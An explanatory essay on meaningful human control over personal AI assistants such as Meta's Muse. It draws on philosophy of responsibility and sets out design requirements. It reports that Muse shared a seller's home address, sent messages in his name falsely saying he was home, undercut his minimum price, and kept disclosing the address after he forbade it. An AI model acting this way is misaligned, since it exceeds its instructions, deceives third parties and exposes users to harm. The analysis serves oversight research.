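# Meaningful human control over personal AI assistants that act for their users

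## What personal AI assistants do, and why a human in the loop is not enough

A personal AI assistant plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user. It may answer their email, book their travel, negotiate a price or spend their money. The standard of meaningful human control requires that a person can steer such a system according to their own reasons, and that at least one person can answer for what it does. The phrase comes from debates about weapons. The standard matters for assistants because people now hand over decisions they used to make themselves, and sometimes their only involvement is tapping a button.

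*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a book-length study from Google DeepMind, defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that people direct in ordinary language. Its function is to plan and carry out a series of steps for a user, in one or more domains, in line with that user's expectations. Planning and carrying out steps distinguishes it from a chatbot that only answers questions. The reference to expectations is awkward because users leave most of theirs unstated. An assistant that acts against those expectations is failing at its function, but it still meets the definition, which concerns what the system is for.

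Earlier assistants like Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa used narrow AI for particular tasks, such as turning text into speech or sorting a request into a known type. Newer assistants run on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that can handle requests nobody programmed in advance.

### How an assistant works

*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who types "get me a better mobile phone contract". The model turns this goal into a plan: fetch a list of contracts from a price-comparison site, choose the best, authorise the switch, cancel the old contract, and arrange payment of the cancellation fee from the user's bank account. To carry out the first step, it makes a tool call, which is a structured request to another program, such as a browser, a mail account or a payment service. The model uses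 the result to choose the next step, and the plan may change if, for example, the old contract still has three months to run. The cycle repeats until the model treats the goal as met or pauses to ask the user something.

Personal AI assistants use the same kind of models as chatbots, but they add this loop, which lets them keep acting while the user isn't watching.

The user states a goal once, and the assistant then makes many smaller choices, most of which the user never sees. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* describes a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant sends it beyond the in-house team, causing a privacy breach that it could have prevented by asking first. But an assistant that asks about everything saves no time, and this trade-off between asking too little and asking too much recurs throughout the subject.

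Meta's assistant, Muse, shows how one provider (the company that builds or runs an assistant) handles that trade-off. Muse runs in its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. A separate program called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet and allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Meta promised that Muse would check with users before sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase, that it would show a complete audit trail, and that each person "stays in control". Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta's executives also said people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Meta lets lower-risk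 tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them.

### The assistants in use in late 2026

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*. About a quarter of users used it daily, and shopping was the most common use, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*.

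OpenAI introduced its own assistants, called Dots, the same month. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reported that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month and to paying users in Europe, with a new view of what a Dot is doing and a way to stop its tasks. Dots can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, including Gmail and the grocery service Instacart, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). The same report gives OpenAI's figure of more than 100 million paying subscribers, which counts everyone who pays for ChatGPT, whether or not they use a Dot. Like Meta, OpenAI has been reducing how often its assistants interrupt users. Its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), advertised that a Dot was now less likely to ask for permission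 the user had already given but would still check before important actions.

There are smaller rivals too. The startup Instinct offers an agent, and Elon Musk's X put one called Grok Bot into beta in August.

### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's AI agent Muse run the sale of his computer keyboard, partly as an experiment. The sale was on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's site for second-hand goods. The fullest account is an Associated Press story, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*. The Guardian also interviewed both Robb and the buyer, and Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the Guardian's reporting.

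Robb typed in his home address as the pickup location. When he asked Muse to deal with his Marketplace messages, he was given the options "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". He chose "Allow Always", a standing permission that covers later actions without a new request.

On a Saturday, a man named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available and immediately got a yes. The price was $15, according to the screenshots described in Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user's address*. Muse sent him Robb's address, and Usman said he would try to come between 8 and 10 that evening. He arrived at about 9:15 with his wife and daughter and texted that he was outside. He got the reply "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, but Robb was not there, had not written the message, and did not know about Usman. Nobody came down, so Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. About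 an hour later, he received an apology in Robb's name, also not written by Robb, saying that he had got tied up.

Muse only then told Robb about the evening, according to *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, SMARTmania's Czech account of the case. Muse acknowledged that telling the buyer Robb was there had made the no-show worse. Robb replied that it must never again agree to a pickup without checking with him.

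Robb said he believed that Muse would check with him before it shared his address or accepted an offer, whatever he had allowed at the start. But when he went through the logs with Meta, he confirmed that he had approved automatic messages to buyers. The reply template covered by "Allow Always" included the pickup address. Meta found no breach of its privacy rules. By Robb's account, it did promise to explain the permission more clearly, which more or less concedes that his reading of it was a natural one.

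When Robb asked, Muse produced another explanation. According to this account, Muse had wrongly treated the pickup address and the approval of automatic replies as together permitting disclosure. The account also included the sentence "I never asked for consent." The logs are better evidence, because a language model composes such an account afterwards and it may not describe what caused the behaviour.

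The misread button explains only some of what went wrong. On another item, Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, which Meta acknowledged was the agent's error. And after Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address, he asked friends to test it, and five of them got the address. In both cases Muse departed from a clear instruction. In the keyboard sale, it stayed within a permission that was much wider than Robb realised, so a remedy for one kind of failure will not necessarily help with the other.

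This is one anecdote from a reviewer who was deliberately trying out the product, and it doesn't show how often such things happen. The harm was also small. Robb and Usman made up, and Usman later came back and bought something else. Robb worried about a stranger arriving at the door of someone more vulnerable. It is easy to overlook Usman, who was a third party, meaning someone other than the user and the provider who is affected by the assistant's actions. He had pressed no button, and he believed throughout that he was talking to Robb.

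### Where the phrase comes from

On paper, Robb had a good deal of control. He started the process, set the terms, granted the permission and could withdraw it. People who worry about automation often ask for "a human in the loop", a person whose involvement the system needs at some point, and Robb seems to fit that description. The people who coined the phrase "meaningful human control" were objecting to taking reassurance from this kind of involvement.

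*Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, was a reply to the UK government. Ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Yet the Ministry of Defence had stated in a 2011 doctrine note that it would be only a small technical step for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. Both statements could be true only if "human control" meant very little. Article 36 argued that it is not enough for a human to set some parameters of a weapon's mission, since a human always does so. It called for human control over each individual attack. The operator should have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects; a human should take a positive action to start the attack; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack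 should be accountable for the outcome.

Three years later, Roff and Moyes (2016) reduced the idea to two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats meeting in Geneva. The first is that a machine applying force without any human control is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not substantively in control. They acknowledged that "meaningful" mainly stood in for a definition still to be negotiated. They also left open whether people should control the technology itself or the wider situation in which they use it.

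This openness helped the phrase spread. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) recounts that many states preferred it to a flat ban on autonomous weapons because it left room for some autonomy, people without technical training could understand it, and no one had to define "autonomy". Researchers have since applied the concept to automated vehicles, medical robots and software that supports decisions.

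The fit with assistants is imperfect. Selling a keyboard for $15 doesn't put lives at risk, and a seller who had to review every message as carefully as a missile strike would be better off writing the messages themselves. An assistant's user is also a customer with a phone, without the training and chain of command that a weapon's operator has. Still, choosing "Allow Always" looks much like setting the parameters of a mission and then leaving.

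### Why presence is not enough

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives three reasons why being present, or even being a cause of what happens, is not enough for control.

A person in the loop may be able to affect some parts of a process but not the parts that matter more morally, or may lack enough information or options to use the influence they have. Robb could have edited his listing at any time that Saturday, but he needed to know that a family was on its way to his building, and he heard about it only after they had left.

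Making a real causal difference through a deliberate act is not enough for meaningful control either. The person may be unable to respond appropriately in the circumstances, or may not understand what the system can do. This lack of understanding matters most in the keyboard sale. Robb tapped intentionally, and the address would presumably have stayed private if he hadn't. But he misjudged what the tap would set in motion so badly that it gave him little control over the outcome.

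The remaining reason is that the human in the loop cannot always fairly be held responsible for a harm. Some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, but others, especially criminal responsibility, usually require knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a government or a company assigns responsibility to a human who lacked these, the attribution may be unfair, and courts may have trouble enforcing it. The result is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible because nobody had the needed control or knowledge.

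It is debatable whether the keyboard sale left such a gap. The case for one is that neither Robb nor anyone at Meta knew about the deal, the automatic replies ran as the permission allowed, and Muse cannot take the blame. But Meta designed the permission and chose how to describe it, and Robb accepted it without finding out what it covered, so it seems more natural to say that they share the responsibility than that nobody bears any. (Who should pay when an assistant's mistake costs money is a separate question.) The gap would be harder to deny if the permission had been clear, the user had been careful, and no engineer could have foreseen the failure.

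More human involvement is not always better. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control, since machines can be faster and more accurate than people and avoid some human weaknesses, such as driving drunk. Many human sellers forget appointments too. There are four main views on which kind of control is worth having over an assistant. The first is that the assistant's behaviour should change when the relevant human reasons or facts change, and should be traceable to a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. The second is that the user should supervise the assistant as it works, approve its important actions and step in when something goes wrong. The third draws on the law of agency, the body of rules for people who act on behalf of others, and bases control on the mandate, meaning the authority a user gives an assistant together with its purposes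 and limits. The fourth is that adequate control over such assistants may be impossible, however well anyone designs the permissions, the supervision or the law.

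## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory about people and extend it to machines. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tried to say when a person is morally responsible for what they do. Their theory is compatibilist, which means people can be responsible even if genes, upbringing and circumstances cause everything they do. Some other philosophers think responsibility requires a special human power to act outside that chain of causes. Machines lack this power, so on this view human responsibility may end wherever a machine takes over a decision. Compatibilists can avoid this conclusion because they look at the kind of process that led to an action, and that process can run partly through a machine.

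### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza use the term "guidance control" for the kind of control that responsibility requires. Every action comes from a mechanism, such as deliberation, habit or a craving. A person has guidance control over the action if the mechanism is moderately responsive to reasons and is the person's own.

An agoraphobic may see someone in trouble on the street, agree that they ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. The fear would keep them inside even if they had very strong reasons to go out, so they lack guidance control and it seems unfair to blame them. Responsiveness to reasons need only be moderate, which keeps the standard realistic. As Veluwenkamp (2022) explains the theory, the mechanism must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in some. People who sometimes ignore a good reason therefore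 still have guidance control.

A mechanism is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. To do so, they must see that their decisions affect the world and that other people may react morally to those effects, and have suitable evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition because they know the coin is random and so can't blame it for the result. A brainwashed person doesn't meet it, because even if they reason well, the reasoning is somebody else's.

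Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the two conditions to machines by borrowing the idea that human thinking extends beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. If that is right, an autonomous system can be part of the mechanism through which a person acts, and the conditions apply to the person, the software and the interface together. The idea fits a personal AI assistant fairly well, because the assistant writes from the user's account and in the user's name.

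### Tracking

The tracking condition is a version of responsiveness to reasons that draws on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch Roger Federer reach match point against Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final, and you switch off, sure that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. When play resumes, Federer wins this year's final too. Your belief was true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know that he had won, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

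Nozick therefore required that a belief follow the facts, so that you would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. These are subjunctive conditionals, which describe what would happen if things were different. The ordinary "if-then" of formal logic is too weak here because it counts as true whenever its first half is false. For example, "if the user has a secret, the assistant keeps it" would count as true of any assistant whose user has no secrets, even if that assistant would reveal one.

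For an assistant that handles a user's home address, the two conditionals are:

1. If the user had a reason not to share the address, the assistant would not share it.
2. If the user had no such reason and wanted a buyer to come, the assistant would share it.

An assistant that never told anyone anything would satisfy the first conditional, but it would be useless for selling a keyboard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require the system to track the facts that bear on the person's reasons. An assistant that met this requirement would tell a buyer that the user was in if that were true, but not if the user were out.

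The full condition is that a system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Writers in this field use "moral reasons" broadly, to cover goals, plans, values and norms. The condition doesn't exclude probabilistic systems such as language models, but someone has to decide how much reliability is enough, and that depends on the setting. A robot in a hospital, for example, should respond more closely to signs of distress than one in a shop.

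A system can get good results without responding to the relevant human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a classifier that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies and sorted new photos without error. But most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Something similar happened when Meta's assistant, Muse, ran the sale of Matt Robb's keyboard. According to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, Muse sent the message "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27 pm, twelve minutes after the buyer, Usman, reached the building. Muse later suggested changing the automatic replies so that they would not say Robb was home without first confirming it. The reply therefore apparently depended on Usman's messages and not on where Robb was. If Robb had been at home, the same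 reply would have been true and nobody would have complained, even though Muse would have been tracking the facts no better.

The address is a harder case, because Robb did want some buyers to have it. He objected to sharing it before he had agreed to a pickup, so the conditional that matters is "if Robb had not agreed to a pickup, the address would not go out", which was false. Muse responded to the "Allow Always" permission. Users who grant that permission are usually happy with what follows, but the link is only a correlation, like the one between snow and wolves.

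One can defend the first disclosure by saying that Muse can't read minds and that a permission is its best evidence of what a user wants, although a single question to Robb would have settled the matter. This defence doesn't excuse undercutting the minimum price or the later disclosures to Robb's friends, because he had said outright what he wanted. In the keyboard sale, tracking therefore failed for both Robb's reasons and the facts.

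Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can change a system's surroundings as well as its software, so that fewer situations arise that it can't handle. For instance, automated cars could have their own lanes. Similarly, a marketplace could withhold every seller's address until the seller personally confirms a pickup.

### Tracing

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement becomes the tracing condition. The standard example is a drunk driver who causes a crash. The driver is too drunk to respond to reasons at the moment of the crash, but we still hold them responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Their responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

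The mechanism can include a machine and many people, as when an airline pilot relies on a modern airliner's collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally let the system act, though they can override it. Van den Hoven had argued in earlier work that pilots must check the system before they rely on it, or have someone check it for them, because an emergency is a bad time to discover that the cockpit doesn't allow them to do their duty. If a pilot could have checked and didn't, responsibility for a collision may trace back to that omission. But pilots also depend on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed while the pilot did everything right, responsibility traces back to that person. Designers also have a duty to make the pilot's check possible without undue difficulty.

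The condition that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw from this requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

It matters that the same person both understands a system's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. A weapon's programmers might know its limits very well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but think the weapon is better than it is. Nobody means any harm, but there is still a responsibility gap because no individual has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

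The keyboard sale looks a lot like this. Robb knew that his sales were his own responsibility, but he expected Muse to check with him more than it did. Meta knew more about the risks. It knew that users may approve requests by reflex, and Axios reported that Meta had let them limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta also warns that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", according to the Los Angeles Times. It is unclear whether anyone at Meta thought they would have to answer for a stranger turning up at Robb's door.

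Whether tracing failed depends on how strictly one reads the condition. The phrase "in a position to understand" is lenient. Meta's designers could have worked out that a seller might tap "Allow Always" without realising that the reply template contained his address, and that people would blame Meta for the result. On that reading tracing holds, if only just, and it leads mainly to Meta. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people along the chain to be able and motivated to prevent the harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards. Nobody involved in the sale seems to have been both able and motivated to prevent it on the Saturday night.

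Robb could have checked beforehand, like the pilot. Before letting Muse deal with real buyers, he could have asked some friends to pose as buyers, as he later did. But that seems a lot to ask of someone selling a $15 keyboard, which is a good reason to put more weight on the designers' duty to make checking easy.

Researchers can study both conditions by asking users what they believe. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers applied tracking and tracing in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features, and it proposes similar interviews about software agents. It suggests asking people when they believe human approval is required. If Meta had asked Robb this before the sale, his answer would have revealed the misunderstanding.

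### What the conditions allow

This account's strength is that it explains several cases with one idea. The agoraphobic, the soldier who fires because a light came on and the seller who taps "Allow Always" each affect what happens, or could, but none of them has meaningful control. The account requires that the system would behave differently if the human reasons were different. A system can meet that standard for hours with nobody watching, so a human doesn't have to approve every action.

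Control is therefore compatible with a great deal of autonomy. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), which applies the account to works made with generative AI, distinguishes between causal and normative control. Someone has causal control if they are technically able to intervene. They have normative control if the intervention is informed and justified and they are competent to make it. Robb had causal control throughout the evening of the sale but very little normative control, because he didn't know there was anything to intervene in.

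Advance authorisation can in principle be enough for meaningful human control. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launching it, even if no human takes part in the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't have to be close in time to the action, but they object that following a procedure doesn't give a commander the understanding that tracing requires. A standing permission has the same weakness, since a user can grant it correctly without understanding it.

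The person in control also need not be the user. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that the account is meant for systems that many people help to build and run, and that the two conditions need to hold for only some of those people. This makes sense for cars, which should obey traffic law even when the driver would rather not, but it is less reassuring for personal assistants. An assistant that reliably acted on its provider's reasons, supervised by a provider's engineer who understood it perfectly, could count as under meaningful human control even if its user had hardly any control over it.

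Control doesn't guarantee good goals either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They conclude that the weapon satisfies both conditions, because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong, and the commander is clearly culpable. A fraudster's AI assistant could satisfy the conditions in the same way.

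### Near and distant reasons

The instruction to "track the user's reasons" is too vague on its own, because a person usually has many reasons for the same action. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, or to be in bed early enough to do well at work the next day. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed a scale that orders these reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. Near reasons tend to be simple and close in time to the action, while distant reasons are broader, like plans, values and social norms.

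The scale is useful because a system can track near reasons perfectly and miss distant ones. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) show in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* how this could happen with an assistant that handles a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Her near reasons are to send this draft or arrange that meeting. Her distant reasons include keeping unpublished work confidential and staying on good terms with collaborators. Each email could be just what she asked for, while together the emails slowly damaged her group's reputation.

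A human secretary would learn many of these distant reasons through training and from colleagues. The research leader could also ask whether the secretary saw why something mattered, and correct them if they didn't. Baum and colleagues argue that none of this works reliably with an AI agent, so the user has to state her distant reasons in advance, in what they call a normative agenda. It contains rules, values, constraints and the conditions under which the agent must refer a matter back to her. She revises it after inspecting what the agent has done.

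This is probably right about reasons that are particular to one person. It is less convincing for common ones, since a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has had ample opportunity to learn that people are careful about giving strangers their home address. Writing a reason down isn't always enough either. Robb's instruction to keep his address private was as explicit as any agenda could be, and Muse didn't follow it. People also often discover their distant reasons only when something goes against them. Robb, for example, made his rule about checking before any pickup only after one had gone wrong.

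A system with several reasons to respond to needs a way to choose between them. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes two rules that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggested for cars. The car should respond to a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one, and among the reasons that pass this test, it should respond to the nearest. In their example, Lucy wants to drive her automated car herself, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over because her wish to drive has come into conflict with her more distant interest in safety.

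With rules like these, and some grasp of what Robb cared about, Muse would have withheld the address. His near reason, to answer a buyer quickly, conflicted with his more distant wish that strangers not turn up without warning. But the rules let distant reasons block near ones, which suits traffic safety better than everyday life. If a user who is saving for a house asked for an expensive dinner reservation, the assistant would have to refuse. Most people would find that intolerable, and it also raises the question of which of a user's preferences should count.

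### Reasons that motivate and reasons that justify

Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition is ambiguous, because "reason" has two meanings. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and on a standard view it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative reason. The distinction applies to both near and distant reasons, since a person can be mistaken about their life plans as easily as about the weather.

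Writers who apply the tracking condition to real systems tend to define reasons as intentions, plans or whatever else motivates people. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake and appeals to Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control. Drug addicts with irresistible cravings act on motivating reasons, since they want the high and believe the drug will provide it. If they lack control, it is because they can't respond to the facts that count against taking the drug. Guidance control must therefore concern normative reasons, and so must tracking if it is to inherit its plausibility from guidance control.

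In the keyboard sale, Robb tapped "Allow Always" because he wanted to save effort and believed Muse would still check with him. An assistant that tracked only these motivating reasons could accept the tap as standing permission. But Muse was not going to check with him, and that was a reason not to grant the permission. An assistant that tracked normative reasons would have had grounds to stop and ask.

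Kozlovski replies that such an assistant could become overbearing. He imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. A defender of Veluwenkamp might answer that an adult's right to run their own life is itself a normative reason to do what they ask. This answer seems sound, but it leaves the hard part to the designer, who must decide how much that right weighs against the college fund.

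Veluwenkamp's reading also changes the verdict on the commander who orders an unlawful attack. The weapon tracked only the commander's motivating reasons. If tracking means responding to the facts that count for or against an attack, the weapon fails to track reasons, and it becomes much harder for a system with bad goals to count as under meaningful human control.

The second half of Veluwenkamp's paper concerns the use of tracking to identify who is responsible. Some of the account's supporters use it this way because they think the person whose reasons the system follows is the person in control. This works only if reasons belong to particular people. A reason is agent-relative if it depends on who you are, as when I should visit a woman in hospital because she is *my* mother. It is agent-neutral if anyone in the same circumstances would have it, as when I should visit her because the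 visit would produce a lot of happiness. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, a user's reasons are also the designer's reasons, so an assistant's tracking of them doesn't identify either person as responsible.

Veluwenkamp sees three ways for supporters to respond. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with a popular family of moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they couldn't rely on Fischer and Ravizza for support. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing, which he prefers.

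His preferred option works well for assistants, and accepting it doesn't require taking sides on utilitarianism. An assistant might follow its user's reasons for years while the user has no idea how it works or what it could do. If it then went wrong, it would be odd to hold the user responsible just because it had followed their reasons until then. In the keyboard sale, the failure of tracking shows that Muse behaved badly, but who should answer for it depends on what Robb and Meta each understood.

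### When the reasons don't settle the choice

Even an assistant that knew every relevant reason might not know what to do. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. His main example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is someone who must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, yet they don't seem exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. Raz thought people are in this kind of position most of the time.

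Kozlovski argues that the existing proposals don't help. Restricting an assistant to normative reasons doesn't solve the problem, because the reasons for law and for the clarinet are both good ones. A moral operational design domain, which states explicitly where a system may act and what it must and must not do, rules out some options but can still leave several to choose from. He also objects that the scale of near and distant reasons, if it gives each reason a numerical value, assumes a common unit of measurement that may not exist. This objection may be too demanding, since the scale's two rules only require the reasons to be ordered, which doesn't take a common unit. But an order doesn't help when the competing reasons are equally near, as when one flight is cheaper and another leaves at a better time.

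Supporters of the tracking condition have a fairly good argument that an assistant can meet it even when the user's reasons don't favour one option. The condition requires behaviour to change when the relevant reasons change, but it doesn't obviously require those reasons to single out one action. An assistant that books either of two flights, but would have booked neither if the user had needed to be home by noon, is still responding to reasons. This degree of responsiveness is probably all anyone wants for small decisions.

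The problem is more serious for tracing, because someone has to be able to answer for the choice. Kozlovski imagines an AI meal planner that recommends a banana over a pear and, when asked why, cites the banana's creaminess. The user asks whether creaminess is better than the pear's sweetness. The planner replies that it isn't, and that there were good reasons for the pear too, but that it chose the banana simply because the banana is creamy. This explains why a banana is an acceptable dessert, but not why the planner chose it over the pear. Similarly, if a system recommends patient A over patient B for an organ transplant when either choice would have been reasonable, a doctor who follows the recommendation can't justify it by naming one point in A's favour.

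Kozlovski sketches some possible remedies and leaves others to develop them. Designers could make a vague standard more precise by picking one reasonable interpretation, such as taking "best flight" to mean the cheapest flight that arrives before six. The designer then makes the trade-off, and the user should be able to find out about it. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests instead that a person in this position can commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. She thinks people shape who they are through such commitments. On her view, an assistant that quietly picks the law career, or even the city for a long holiday, has taken over something its user ought to do.

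A system could also decline to make a recommendation whenever the reasons don't settle the choice. But if Raz is right about how often that happens, an assistant that followed this policy strictly would return many decisions to the user. It should probably choose freely when little is at stake and leave the larger choices to the user. This doesn't excuse Muse's handling of the keyboard sale, because Robb had good reason to want to know that someone was coming to his home, and there was no serious reason against telling him.

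## The design requirements of transparency, intervention and contestability

Tracking and tracing describe an assistant under control, but not how to build one. An engineer told that a system must respond to the relevant human reasons still has to work out whose reasons those are, how software could recognise them, and how to check that the system responds to them. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to close this gap in *Meaningful human control* with four properties that a design team can work on.

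The group included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, and it reached the properties by structured brainstorming. It took meaningful human control as the goal and the two conditions as the principle, collected ideas for designs that would connect them, and sorted the ideas into themes. The properties are therefore not strict deductions, and another group might have divided them up differently. Still, the reasoning behind them is easy to follow:

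1. An assistant can respond to the relevant reasons only if somebody has settled which reasons count in which situations. It therefore needs a moral operational design domain, an explicit statement of where it may act, what it must do there and what it must not do.
2. Writing the reasons down helps only if the user and the assistant take them to mean the same thing. They need compatible representations of the task and of each other.
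3. Some mistakes will happen anyway, so a person needs the ability and the authority to bring the assistant back into its domain.
4. People may do all this conscientiously and still leave no way to connect a bad result to anyone's decision, which tracing requires. The assistant's actions therefore need explicit links to people who are aware of their responsibility.

These four properties come in degrees. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think a system must have each of them to some degree to be under meaningful human control, but that having all four may not be enough.

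*Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) adapted the properties to personal assistants. The table paraphrases both versions of each property and adds the design requirement that the property supports.

| Original property (Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues) | Version for assistants (Kuilman and colleagues) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
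| The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI stays inside it | The user knows what the assistant should and should not do | Transparency |
| People and AI have suitable and compatible representations of the system and its context | The user can understand the assistant's course of action and ask about it | Transparency |
| The relevant people have the ability and authority to control the system, so they can act on their responsibility | The user or someone else can observe the assistant's decision-making and step in when they think it necessary | Intervention |
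| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who are aware of their responsibility | The user learns what course the assistant is on and what will follow from it | Transparency, and a basis for contestability |

### What changes between the two versions

The moral operational design domain extends an idea from the car industry. Carmakers specify the conditions in which an automated driving system should work, such as types of road and weather, and the human driver is responsible outside those conditions. The specification covers what the system *can* do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what it *ought* to do, and they illustrate the difference with a hammer, which can hit a nail or a person. Common sense is enough for using a hammer, but for more complex systems, designers have to find out what matters to the people affected, write it down and build limits into the software.

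Some limits are easy to enforce. Many aircraft have flight envelope protection, which blocks commands that would take the plane outside its safe range, and a spending cap limits an assistant's purchases in a similar way. An instruction like "be considerate to the seller" is harder to enforce, and people disagree about what it means. The boundaries of the domain therefore remain imprecise, and a person has to be able to decide when the system should go outside them.

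The version for assistants requires the user to know the assistant's duties. Read literally, this requirement could be met by a provider that publishes a list of duties the assistant doesn't follow. Kuilman and colleagues clearly don't intend that, since they say elsewhere that the assistant ought to keep to its domain, but a design team should keep the original wording.

The second property is also narrower in the version for assistants, which mentions only the user's understanding of the assistant. The original also covers the system's representation of the user, because a driver may believe that the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, and then nobody is steering. The system's understanding of the user mattered just as much in the keyboard sale, where nothing in the system registered that Matt Robb had misunderstood "Allow Always".

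The links between actions and people run in two directions. A forward link means that someone making a morally important decision knows at the time that they are responsible for what the AI then does. A backward link means that anyone can find the human decisions that led to a consequence. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition, but think it is necessary for checking whether tracing holds. It is also hard to achieve when many people and pieces of software contribute to one result.

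For assistants, this property becomes a duty to inform the user, which is useful but could make the user the responsible person by default, simply for having received the information. The doctoral dissertation *AI that Glitters is not Gold* (Kuilman, 2025) gives a reason to resist this. Technology encourages people to act in certain ways without forcing them, and facts about who caused a harm and who knew what don't settle who ought to answer for it. Tracing therefore needs moral standards as well as records. Robb's log showed that he had approved automatic messages, but not how much of the blame belonged to the people who designed the button.

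### Transparency: what to show, to whom and when

Before the assistant starts, the user needs to know its domain and what each permission covers, including the personal data it releases. Before an important action, they need to see the details. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of an airline booking, where the customer should see the exact itinerary, the final price, the travellers' names and any restrictions. Asking only "Shall I proceed?" gives the customer too little information, and asking after the payment is too late.

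While the assistant works, the user needs to know what it is doing and what they can still change. Afterwards, they need a record of each important action and the permission that allowed it.

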